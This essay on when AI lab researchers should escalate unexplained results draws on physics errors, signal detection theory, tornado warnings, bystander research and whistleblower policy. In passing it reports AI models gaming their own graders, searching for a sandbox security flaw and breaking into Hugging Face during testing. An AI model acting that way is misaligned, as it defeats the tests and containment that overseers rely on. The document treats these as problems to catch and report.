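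Reich (2012) reported in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that the physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the team had not done the decisive checks before going public. His question is hard to answer, because OPERA's own members found the loose cable by repeating a measurement they had last made in 2007. The work took less than three months, about as long as the dissenters had asked for. In the meantime, theorists had rushed out papers to explain an effect that did not exist, and the team had fallen out badly. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, objected mainly to how Ereditato had presented the result to the media, and thought he had failed to make clear that it was preliminary, although CERN's press release had said that the result needed independent measurements.

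The critics have the better case, because the team could have sought help without a press conference. It could have asked CERN for the shorter pulses and asked the neighboring experiments to compare clocks while its own members measured the fiber again. The story might still have leaked, but as a check in progress rather than a six-sigma result. Even so, the mistake mostly wasted physicists' time and hurt their reputations, and nobody was in danger while they looked for the fault.

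### When the fault is part of the finding

AI researchers also have to work out why a score changed. Suppose a new model's score on a test of hacking skill doubles. The model may be much better at hacking. But the grader, the program or model that marks the answers, may be accepting wrong ones, or the answers may have leaked into the training data, so that the model is remembering them.

A researcher can test each of these explanations. To test the grader, the researcher can read some of the accepted answers and submit others that are plainly wrong. To test for a leak, the researcher can write new questions of the same difficulty, since a model that had memorized the old answers should do much worse on them. If the grader makes few mistakes and the score stays about the same on the new questions, the model has probably improved. Reading 20 answers may take an hour, while writing good new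 questions can take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the grader.

A model can learn to exploit a fault in its own test, so finding the fault may not settle the matter. In physics it usually does, because the particles being measured don't cause faults in the equipment. If a grader accepts wrong answers because the model has found a way to fool it, the grader is broken and the model is also cheating. In OpenAI's sandbox case, the weakness was an ordinary security flaw, but the model had searched for it. A researcher who finds a bug should therefore also find out whether the model was using it and, if so, how it learned to.

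Failing to reproduce a behavior is also only weak evidence that the original result was a mistake, because models can respond differently each time they attempt a task. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, ten more runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A researcher would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. Bell similarly got weeks of blank recordings, even though the signal was real. When a behavior does recur, it is worth repeating the test with a different team's code and grader to check whether the original setup caused it, as the second telescope at Cambridge did for Bell's signal.

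The model may still be running while staff check the result. If it does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and staff give it 50,000 tasks a day, a four-day check allows about 20 more incidents. Training can also carry the problem into a later model, as when GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the source of its goblins. Pausing has drawbacks too, and how likely a problem must be to justify a pause depends on how those drawbacks compare with the harm.

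### How much proof each audience needs

A researcher needs very little proof before telling a colleague. It should take only a few minutes to save the log, reread the part that looks wrong, and write down what seemed odd. "This looks strange and I don't know why" is enough reason to speak up. The colleague may know at once that someone changed the sandbox that morning, and if not, both of them can now check.

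Escalating to someone who can pause the work takes up more of other people's time, so the researcher should first do the quick checks, confirming that the log is complete and comes from the right model, and that the grader or sandbox was working as intended. The researcher does not have to show that the problem is real. The report can list which explanations the checks have ruled out, which remain, and how long it would take to test those. It helps to set a deadline before starting, such as the end of the day, and to report whatever is still unexplained by then. If the model is running and could do damage that would be hard to undo, the researcher should report at once and can continue the checks in the meantime. The recipient can then order a short pause, which is usually easy to reverse.

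The threshold for telling the public should be much higher, because a company cannot easily take back an announcement, and outsiders can rarely inspect the logs or equipment behind it. Before the announcement, a separate team should have reproduced the result with different tools, and someone who doubts it should have had time to look for faults like OPERA's loose cable. OPERA's result in September 2011 was strong enough to share with CERN and the neighboring experiments, but not with the world's press. An AI company may have to speak sooner if people outside it are in danger and could protect themselves, and it should then say which checks it has not finished.

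## Weighing false alarms against missed signals

Quick checks often leave a researcher unsure. They may confirm that the log is complete and the sandbox was working, but the odd behavior could still be harmless. The researcher then needs an escalation threshold, meaning how probable a serious problem has to seem before it is worth reporting. The right threshold can be below 1 percent if a missed problem would do far more harm than an unnecessary report. Signal detection theory is the standard way to calculate this threshold.

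### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose an experienced researcher scored every odd result by how alarming it looked. Serious problems would score higher on average than harmless oddities, but the two groups would overlap, because a misconfigured sandbox can produce a frightening log and a real problem can look like a minor glitch. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which can mean that someone is angry or only concentrating, so even careful observers will misjudge some scowls.

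Researchers still have to decide whether to escalate an early result. They can make two errors, false alarms and missed signals (or misses), and they can be right in two ways. Reporting a serious problem is a hit, and staying silent about a harmless oddity is a correct rejection.

How often each outcome occurs depends partly on discriminability (d′, or "d-prime"). This is the difference between the average scores of serious problems and harmless oddities, divided by the standard deviation within each group. At a d′ of 0, the researcher is guessing. At 1.5, if the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen serious problem looks more alarming than a randomly chosen harmless oddity about 86 percent of the time.

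Whether a researcher reports an early result also depends on their criterion, the score above which they report. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both. Only a higher d′, meaning a better ability to tell real signals from noise, can reduce false alarms and missed signals at once.

American weather forecasters appear to have raised their criterion for issuing tornado warnings in 2012 without getting better or worse at forecasting. Government reviews of the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011 had called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018) analyzed 31 years of warnings in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. Forecasters gave advance warning of 70 percent of tornadoes in 2011, but only about half from 2013 to 2016. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes. The false alarm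 ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, fell only about half as much as the detection rate, while d′, a measure of forecasting skill, stayed roughly constant. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated how much harm each kind of error does.

If false alarms fall after a manager complains about them, researchers may have become more accurate, or they may just be reporting less. A lab could easily mistake less reporting for better judgment, and it cannot tell which has happened without looking for problems nobody reported.

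### The rule for reporting

Let p be the probability that an odd result is serious, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the researcher reports, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) · C_FA, because the result may be harmless. If the researcher stays silent, it is p · C_miss. Reporting is the better choice when

(1 − p) · C_FA < p · C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

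The threshold for escalating a result is a 50 percent chance that it is real if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and it falls to 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad.

The researcher has to estimate p from two things. The first is the base rate, π, the share of odd results that turn out to be serious. The second is the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable this evidence would be if the problem were serious than if it were harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the result is serious are

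p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] · L

Combining this with the rule for p shows that the researcher should report when L is greater than

β = [(1 − π) / π] · [C_FA / C_miss]

The first bracket is large when serious problems are rare, so escalation requires stronger evidence. The second is small when misses do serious harm, so weaker evidence is enough. If the scores form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless oddities and on d′ for serious problems, the best criterion is (ln β)/d′ + d′/2.

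### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Researchers at a lab see 400 unusual results a year, of which 2 percent, or eight, are serious. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish serious results from the rest, is 1.5. A false alarm uses up 2 person-days, the time a colleague needs for a first look, and a miss uses up 500.

The threshold is 2/(2 + 500), or about 0.4 percent. Since 2 percent of odd results are serious, the chance that an average one is serious is about five times the threshold. Researchers should therefore report an odd result unless it looks clearly more harmless than most. In the formula, β is 49 × 0.004, or about 0.196, and the best criterion is about −0.34, slightly below the score of an average harmless odd result.

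With that criterion, about 63 percent of the harmless oddities get a first look, and researchers report about 97 percent of the serious problems. The lab receives about 255 reports a year, or five a week, and only 3 percent of them concern a serious problem. Any higher criterion would leave the lab worse off, even though a manager might conclude from this record that the researchers were too nervous.

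| Reporting policy | Harmless oddities reported (of 392) | Serious problems reported (of 8) | Yearly cost of errors to the lab, in person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 392 | 8 | 784 |
| Best criterion for the lab (−0.34) | 248 | 7.7 | 628 |
| Best criterion for a researcher whose own costs are equal (3.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3,870 |
| Report nothing | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

### What the errors cost the researcher

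The researcher who decides whether to escalate bears only a small part of the harm that a wrong decision does to the lab. A false alarm takes up the researcher's time and may be embarrassing. The harm from a missed signal falls mostly on the company, its users and the public, and nobody may ever learn that the researcher saw anything.

Suppose the two errors are equally bad for the researcher. Then β rises to 49 and the researcher's best criterion moves to about 3.3. Researchers report about 3 percent of the serious problems, or roughly one every four years. The lab does almost as badly as it would if they never reported anything.

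The researchers are as skilled and careful as before, but they report a result only when they think it is more likely than not to be serious. When only 2 percent of odd results are serious, very few look that bad. Better training would not make up for the incentive. Even if their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.5 to 2.5, a very large improvement, they would report only about 38 percent of the serious problems.

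Making false alarms hurt the researcher somewhat less is not enough either. If a false alarm hurt researchers a tenth as much as a miss, those with the original d′ would also report about 38 percent of the serious problems. If it hurt them a fiftieth as much, they would report about 78 percent. To get close to its best criterion, the lab has to remove almost all of the burden of reporting from the researcher. For example, it can assign someone else to do the initial check and give credit for reasonable reports that turn out to be false alarms. Fear of retaliation or a damaged reputation adds to the burden.

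If reporting had no downside for researchers, they might report everything. In the example, that would lose the lab only 156 person-days a year more than the best criterion, whereas the researchers' silence loses it more than 3,200. But the comparison depends on the first look taking little work. If it took 20 person-days, reporting everything would lose the lab 7,840 a year, nearly twice as much as reporting nothing.

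### Making false alarms cheaper

An organization can reduce the disruption each false alarm causes, as well as the number of false alarms. Sutter and Erickson estimated in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* (2010) that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. The warnings covered whole counties, so many people who received them were a safe distance from the storm. In October 2007 the National Weather Service began drawing warnings around individual storms. Sutter and Erickson expected this to save more than 160 million person-hours a year, although the service might issue just as many warnings.

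In a lab, a short first review can do the same. Suppose the lab in the example had no first review, and every report led to a full investigation that took 40 person-days. The best criterion would rise to about 1.7, and researchers would report only 44 percent of the serious problems. The lab would lose about 3,010 person-days a year to errors.

Now suppose a colleague spends 2 person-days on each report before any full investigation. The colleague dismisses nine in ten harmless oddities but also mistakenly dismisses one in 20 serious problems. A false alarm then takes 6 person-days on average (2 + 0.1 × 40), so it makes sense to report much weaker evidence. The lab catches about 81 percent of the serious problems and loses about 1,530 person-days to its errors, half as many as before.

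The benefit of asking a colleague depends on the colleague finding out something new. A colleague who only rereads the same log is likely to make the same mistake as the researcher. They would probably learn more by asking whoever manages the sandbox what changed that morning.

### What the errors cost a lab

In practice, the losses from a false alarm are harder to state in person-days. A false alarm takes up staff time, and if it leads to a pause, the lab also loses computing time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for a day costs $480,000. The loss is smaller if the team can save the training run and use the chips for other work. A pause can also delay a release, which may matter more to the company than the computing bill. A false alarm may also make colleagues less willing to believe the next report.

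A missed signal can lead directly to harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Training may also reinforce a bad habit and carry it into later models, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, and the habit is then harder to remove. If a miss becomes public, it can also damage trust in the company, particularly if an employee had noticed the problem and kept quiet.

Some of this harm falls on people outside the company. A lab that counts only its own losses will therefore set its threshold for escalation too high, for the same reason that a researcher does. If the 500 person-days in the example left out an equal amount of harm to outsiders, the correct threshold would be about 0.2 percent rather than 0.4 percent. A manager can correct a researcher's incentives, but correcting the lab's usually takes regulation, liability or public pressure.

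### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The example also leaves out how false alarms might affect later reports. If 97 percent of reports come to nothing, the people who receive them may stop paying attention. Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984) is usually cited for this fear. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites it for the belief among many weather safety professionals that people who hear too many warnings become complacent and stop protecting themselves.

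Tornado warnings are a good test of the cry-wolf effect, since about three-quarters of those issued in America are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best-known evidence for the effect, using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths.

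Simmons later defended the forecasters' higher threshold on these grounds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But his study only weakly supports the change. It found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more misses to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

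The study also did not measure whether anyone had stopped heeding warnings. Black and Ashley note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* (2011) that Simmons and Sutter acknowledged using casualties as a stand-in for people's response to warnings. Black and Ashley also describe how darkness, forests and hills in the mid-South can hide tornadoes, so fewer people report them. If nobody can confirm a tornado, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Tornadoes at night are also particularly dangerous, so places with many apparent false alarms could have more deaths even if people there still heed warnings. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other influences, but a regression cannot rule out every one.

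Surveys asking people how they responded to warnings have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a severe weather event and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But most had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated the frequency as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's estimates did not predict whether they sheltered, so it is unclear how false alarms could have discouraged them. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

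In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's false alarm ratio and whether its residents protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Most of the earlier hurricane and flood studies that Trainor and colleagues reviewed had also found no cry-wolf effect.

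Experiments avoid the problem of differences between places because researchers decide at random who gets the false alarms. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played a ten-round game. In each round, players saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against extreme weather. In the first nine rounds, about 58 percent of the warnings one group received were false, compared with 25 percent in a group with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the tenth round, the first group offered an average of 305 points and the second offered 330.

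The cry-wolf effect in this game was therefore small, a drop of about 8 percent. It also lasted, since false alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offers about as much as those in the last three. The probability stated in the forecast had a larger effect than the history of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found something similar when volunteers decided whether to salt icy roads. Reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and the quality of decisions. A researcher who reports "perhaps a 3 percent chance that this is serious" may therefore lose less credibility over a false alarm than one who calls it an emergency.

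Air traffic controllers resemble lab staff more than the general public does, because they have the training and information to judge an alert for themselves. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 automatic alerts about aircraft on course to come too close together. Although 47 percent were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them slowly. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

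The evidence from hospitals is more worrying. Nurses in intensive care units face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. Some start to ignore alarms or turn them off. This is known as alarm fatigue, and the US Food and Drug Administration has attributed deaths to it. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a 2005–2006 survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, in which 78 percent said nuisance alarms reduced trust and led clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

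Estimates of the share of hospital alarms that are false vary widely, partly because studies define false alarms differently. *Nurses' Perceptions* gives a range of 86 to 99.5 percent, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that found only 15.3 percent. An accurate alarm can still be useless, for example when a patient's oxygen level dips for only a few seconds. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* reports that fewer than 23 percent of intensive care alarms call for any action.

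Five reports a week across a whole lab are a much lighter burden than hundreds of alarms a day from one patient. A colleague can also explain why they made a report and answer questions about it. Alarm fatigue is therefore a bigger danger for automated monitoring, such as OpenAI's classifiers for reinforcement learning, than for reports from researchers. But if both go to the same person, too many automated alerts could make them slower to read a colleague's message.

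False alarms may do more damage where real problems are rare, because there are few correct alarms to restore confidence. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) describes a simulation of flood warnings in which the cry-wolf effect mattered most in well-protected communities that seldom flooded. In the small town of Carnation, in Washington State, a resident told Nautilus that after many false alarms from an emergency siren, she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real before leaving, which could be fatal in a flood. In a lab, the purpose of the first look is to find out whether the alarm is real, so some skepticism does little harm as long as someone still looks.

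Explaining false alarms afterward may also help. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick write in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) that false alarms generally do not stop people from responding if they understand the basis for the warning. They recommend public reviews after each event. A lab could do this by sending everyone who heard the report a two-line note explaining what caused the false alarm and why the report was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

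The studies suggest that a modest number of false alarms does little harm if they are explained, but a constant stream of unexplained ones can do a lot. A lab should include some loss of credibility among the harms of a false alarm, but the evidence does not justify discouraging reports to prevent that loss.

### What the calculation leaves out

No lab has published the base rate that the formula requires. Brooks and Correia had to assume one even for tornadoes, though they had decades of records to check it against. If only 0.2 percent of the odd results in the example were serious, the best policy would report about 11 percent of the harmless ones, rather than 63 percent, and would catch only 61 percent of the serious ones. A lab can estimate its base rate by fully investigating a random sample of odd results, including ones that nobody thought worth reporting. The sample has to be large,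 because even a lab that investigated 300 and found nothing serious could only be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 percent.

Knowing the base rate may not be enough, because people tend to underweight base rates they read in a summary. They do better when they learn the rates by seeing many cases, according to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*. Researchers who never hear how their reports turned out can't learn this way.

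Some harms cannot be given a defensible estimate. If the harm from a miss in the example were equal to 5,000 person-days instead of 500, researchers should report about 97 percent of the harmless oddities, and if it were equal to 50, about 12 percent. An average can also obscure a small chance of disaster. If one miss in 1,000 did harm equal to a million person-days, that possibility would add 1,000 person-days to the average and triple it. A lab that cannot agree on an estimate can still infer one from its current practice. If its researchers report only problems that seem at least 10 percent likely to be serious, they are treating a miss as only nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the lab can ask whether anyone there agrees with that ratio.

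The example also treats the odd results as separate, though many of the 400 will have a common cause. Fifty strange logs from one misconfigured sandbox need only one investigation. Weak signals can also add up if they are independent. Suppose three teams each see something that is three times as likely if a model has a serious problem as if it doesn't. With a base rate of 2 percent, one such observation raises the probability of a serious problem to about 6 percent, and three independent ones raise it to about 36 percent (3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the original odds). If all three come from the same faulty grader, the second and third add almost nothing, just as OPERA's second measurement added little because it used the same clock.

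## Why people speak up or stay silent

A researcher can decide that a result is worth reporting and still not report it. Suppose the researcher with the sandbox transcript thinks there is a 3 percent chance of a serious problem, well above a sensible threshold, but then remembers that two colleagues opened the same log yesterday and neither mentioned it. They may have found a harmless explanation, or each may have been waiting to see whether anyone else was worried.

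### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley set up this situation in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Male students at Columbia University sat in a waiting room filling in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched for six minutes, and 75 percent of the students who were alone left to report the smoke in that time. Other students sat with two confederates, people working for the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only 10 percent of those students reported it. The rest stayed in the room, some coughing and rubbing their eyes.

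When three real participants waited together, someone reported the smoke in only 38 percent of the groups. Of the students who waited alone, 75 percent reported it. If each member of a group had been as likely to report it, independently of the others, someone would have done so in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

Afterward, the students who had stayed said they had decided the smoke was steam, smog or vapor from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley argued that people in an unclear situation look to others to judge whether it is an emergency, while trying to appear calm themselves. Everyone then sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people have private doubts but wrongly assume that everyone else is confident.

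The experiment was small, with ten students in the confederate condition and eight groups of three. But a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled several decades of experiments and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. An odd transcript is usually ambiguous rather than clearly dangerous, so the effect is probably fairly strong in a lab.

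A colleague's silence is good evidence that a result is harmless only if that colleague would have spoken up about a serious problem. Suppose a researcher thinks an odd result has a 10 percent chance of being a serious problem. If colleagues mention 80 percent of serious problems and 30 percent of harmless oddities, one colleague's silence should lower the estimate to about 3 percent. If they mention only 10 percent of serious problems and 5 percent of harmless oddities, it should barely change, to about 9.5 percent. People on a quiet team can easily give silence as much weight as it would deserve on a talkative one. Asking a colleague "Did you think this was strange?" avoids this mistake, because the colleague then says what they thought.

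### Unspoken rules about the boss

Telling a manager is harder than asking a colleague. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Some feared damaging a relationship or being punished, and others thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, and the study measured whether employees had ever stayed silent, not how often.

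James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied the beliefs behind this silence in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They identified five rules that employees tend to take for granted:

- A boss who helped create something will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
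- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Detert and Edmondson found that people who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. They argued that people learn these beliefs from a lifetime of dealing with authority, so employees may be guarded even with a manager who has never punished anyone.

The rule about solid data makes early results especially hard to escalate, because they rarely come with solid data and almost never with a solution. A researcher who follows it will keep checking long after the quick checks are done. The rule against going over the boss's head also discourages escalation, which often means doing that. These fears add to the personal burden of reporting, which already makes researchers report far less than would be best for the lab.

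A manager can weaken these rules by contradicting them in specific terms. If the manager says, "Tell me about anything you can't explain by the end of the day, even if you have no data," researchers know that a hunch is enough, provided that the manager reacts well the first time someone brings one. A general invitation such as "My door is always open" leaves them unsure.

### Why good teams can look worse

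In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better teams to make fewer errors. She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about errors. The more open units tended to have more detected errors.

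The finding suggests that the number of reported errors can be a poor measure of safety. One team might make 20 errors and report 15, while another makes 40 and reports 10. A manager who saw only the reports would reward the wrong team. A lab would make the same mistake if it judged research groups by how few concerns they raised.

But the study does not prove that the better teams made fewer errors, because nobody had a complete count of the errors. With only eight units, it also could not rule out other explanations for the pattern or show that openness made patients safer. Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. A lab could test whether a quiet team has few problems or is failing to report them by having an outsider read a sample of the team's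 transcripts and compare the findings with the team's reports.

### What OpenAI asks its staff to report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) addresses some of these fears. If employees are unsure whether something counts as misconduct, the company asks them to "tell us anyway." It also encourages them to speak up about anything that "feels off" and could create a serious safety risk to customers or society.

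For AI safety concerns, though, OpenAI prefers that staff start with ordinary discussion, because these concerns can take a lot of context to evaluate. It asks them to escalate if discussion isn't resolving the issue. Starting with discussion makes sense for most odd transcripts, since a colleague can often explain one in five minutes. It works less well when each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

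Employees can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use a hotline that lets them stay anonymous. Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

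The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders, assessed OpenAI's policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. But the nonprofit doubted that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises where the law did not already protect them. It also found no way to appeal an outcome and could not tell how independent the Compliance team was from executives.

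AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, and cites research finding that in over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, the employee had reported internally. That figure alone does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because over 90 percent of all whistleblowers may report internally. Legal advice is sensible for someone about to accuse an executive, but if every researcher who noticed an odd log waited for it, very few early results would reach anyone in time.

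### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some employees who report concerns. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report violations of the law's requirements. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Exactly who counts as a covered employee is unclear. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators removed contractors from the protections.

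The danger also has to be very large. *California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. According to the National Law Review, the employee needs only reasonable cause, even if the concern proves wrong, and can report to a person with authority over them, the state attorney general or federal authorities. But a researcher who has seen one model look for a gap in its sandbox would struggle to connect that to harm on that scale.

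Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. According to the California Legislature, an employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, but this helps only after the employee has suffered retaliation and gone to court.

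Protection elsewhere in the United States is patchier. No single federal law covers whistleblowers, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They favor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September.

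Even the federal proposal fits late warnings better than early ones, because a researcher with an unexplained result may not be able to name a specific danger. It would still help by making people less afraid of what might happen if a small concern grew.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to examine the incident.

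OpenAI says the three employees it fired repeatedly broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the details. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group.

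Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees, the three write that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking information to the press about a model that is harder to monitor.

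Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has released no evidence, possibly for legitimate privacy or security reasons, and METR declined to comment. The three say the reasons they heard concerned outside groups and an email account. None involved reporting a model's behavior to a manager, so the case does not show that OpenAI punishes ordinary escalation, although the three think the stated reasons were a pretext.

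The case shows that the limits on what employees may tell outside safety groups are unclear. OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact government authorities without telling the company first, but treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR is not a government authority, so employees may tell it only what the company has authorized. Korbak and colleagues say that the company was writing the relevant policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They ask it to state clearly how employees may work with such groups.

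They also fear that the dismissals will make people who did nothing wrong afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who cannot find out what their colleagues did will have to guess what is allowed, and cautious ones will assume stricter rules. The company could reduce the damage without discussing the three individuals by publishing examples of what staff may share, with whom, and with whose permission.

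Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's staff became quieter. A drop in reports after October would be hard to interpret anyway, for the same reason as Edmondson's error counts. At least some people in the industry kept talking. In late November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

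Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The report does not establish how many employees share these views or whether they have told their managers, though it does describe employees debating openly inside both companies. Still, the belief that leaders will not act resembles the futility that Milliken and her colleagues heard about, and it could discourage people from reporting odd results.

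### Speaking together

Employees can reduce the risk of speaking up by doing it as a group. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reported 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. An early count found 546 at Anthropic (about 9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab (about 1.9%). The percentages use staff numbers from LinkedIn.

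A letter like this works against pluralistic ignorance. An employee who had worried alone could now see hundreds of colleagues' names, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, which made it safer to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many employees would sign a letter that their employer opposed.

An earlier letter involved more personal risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (text in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage,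 according to Sayidali and colleagues.

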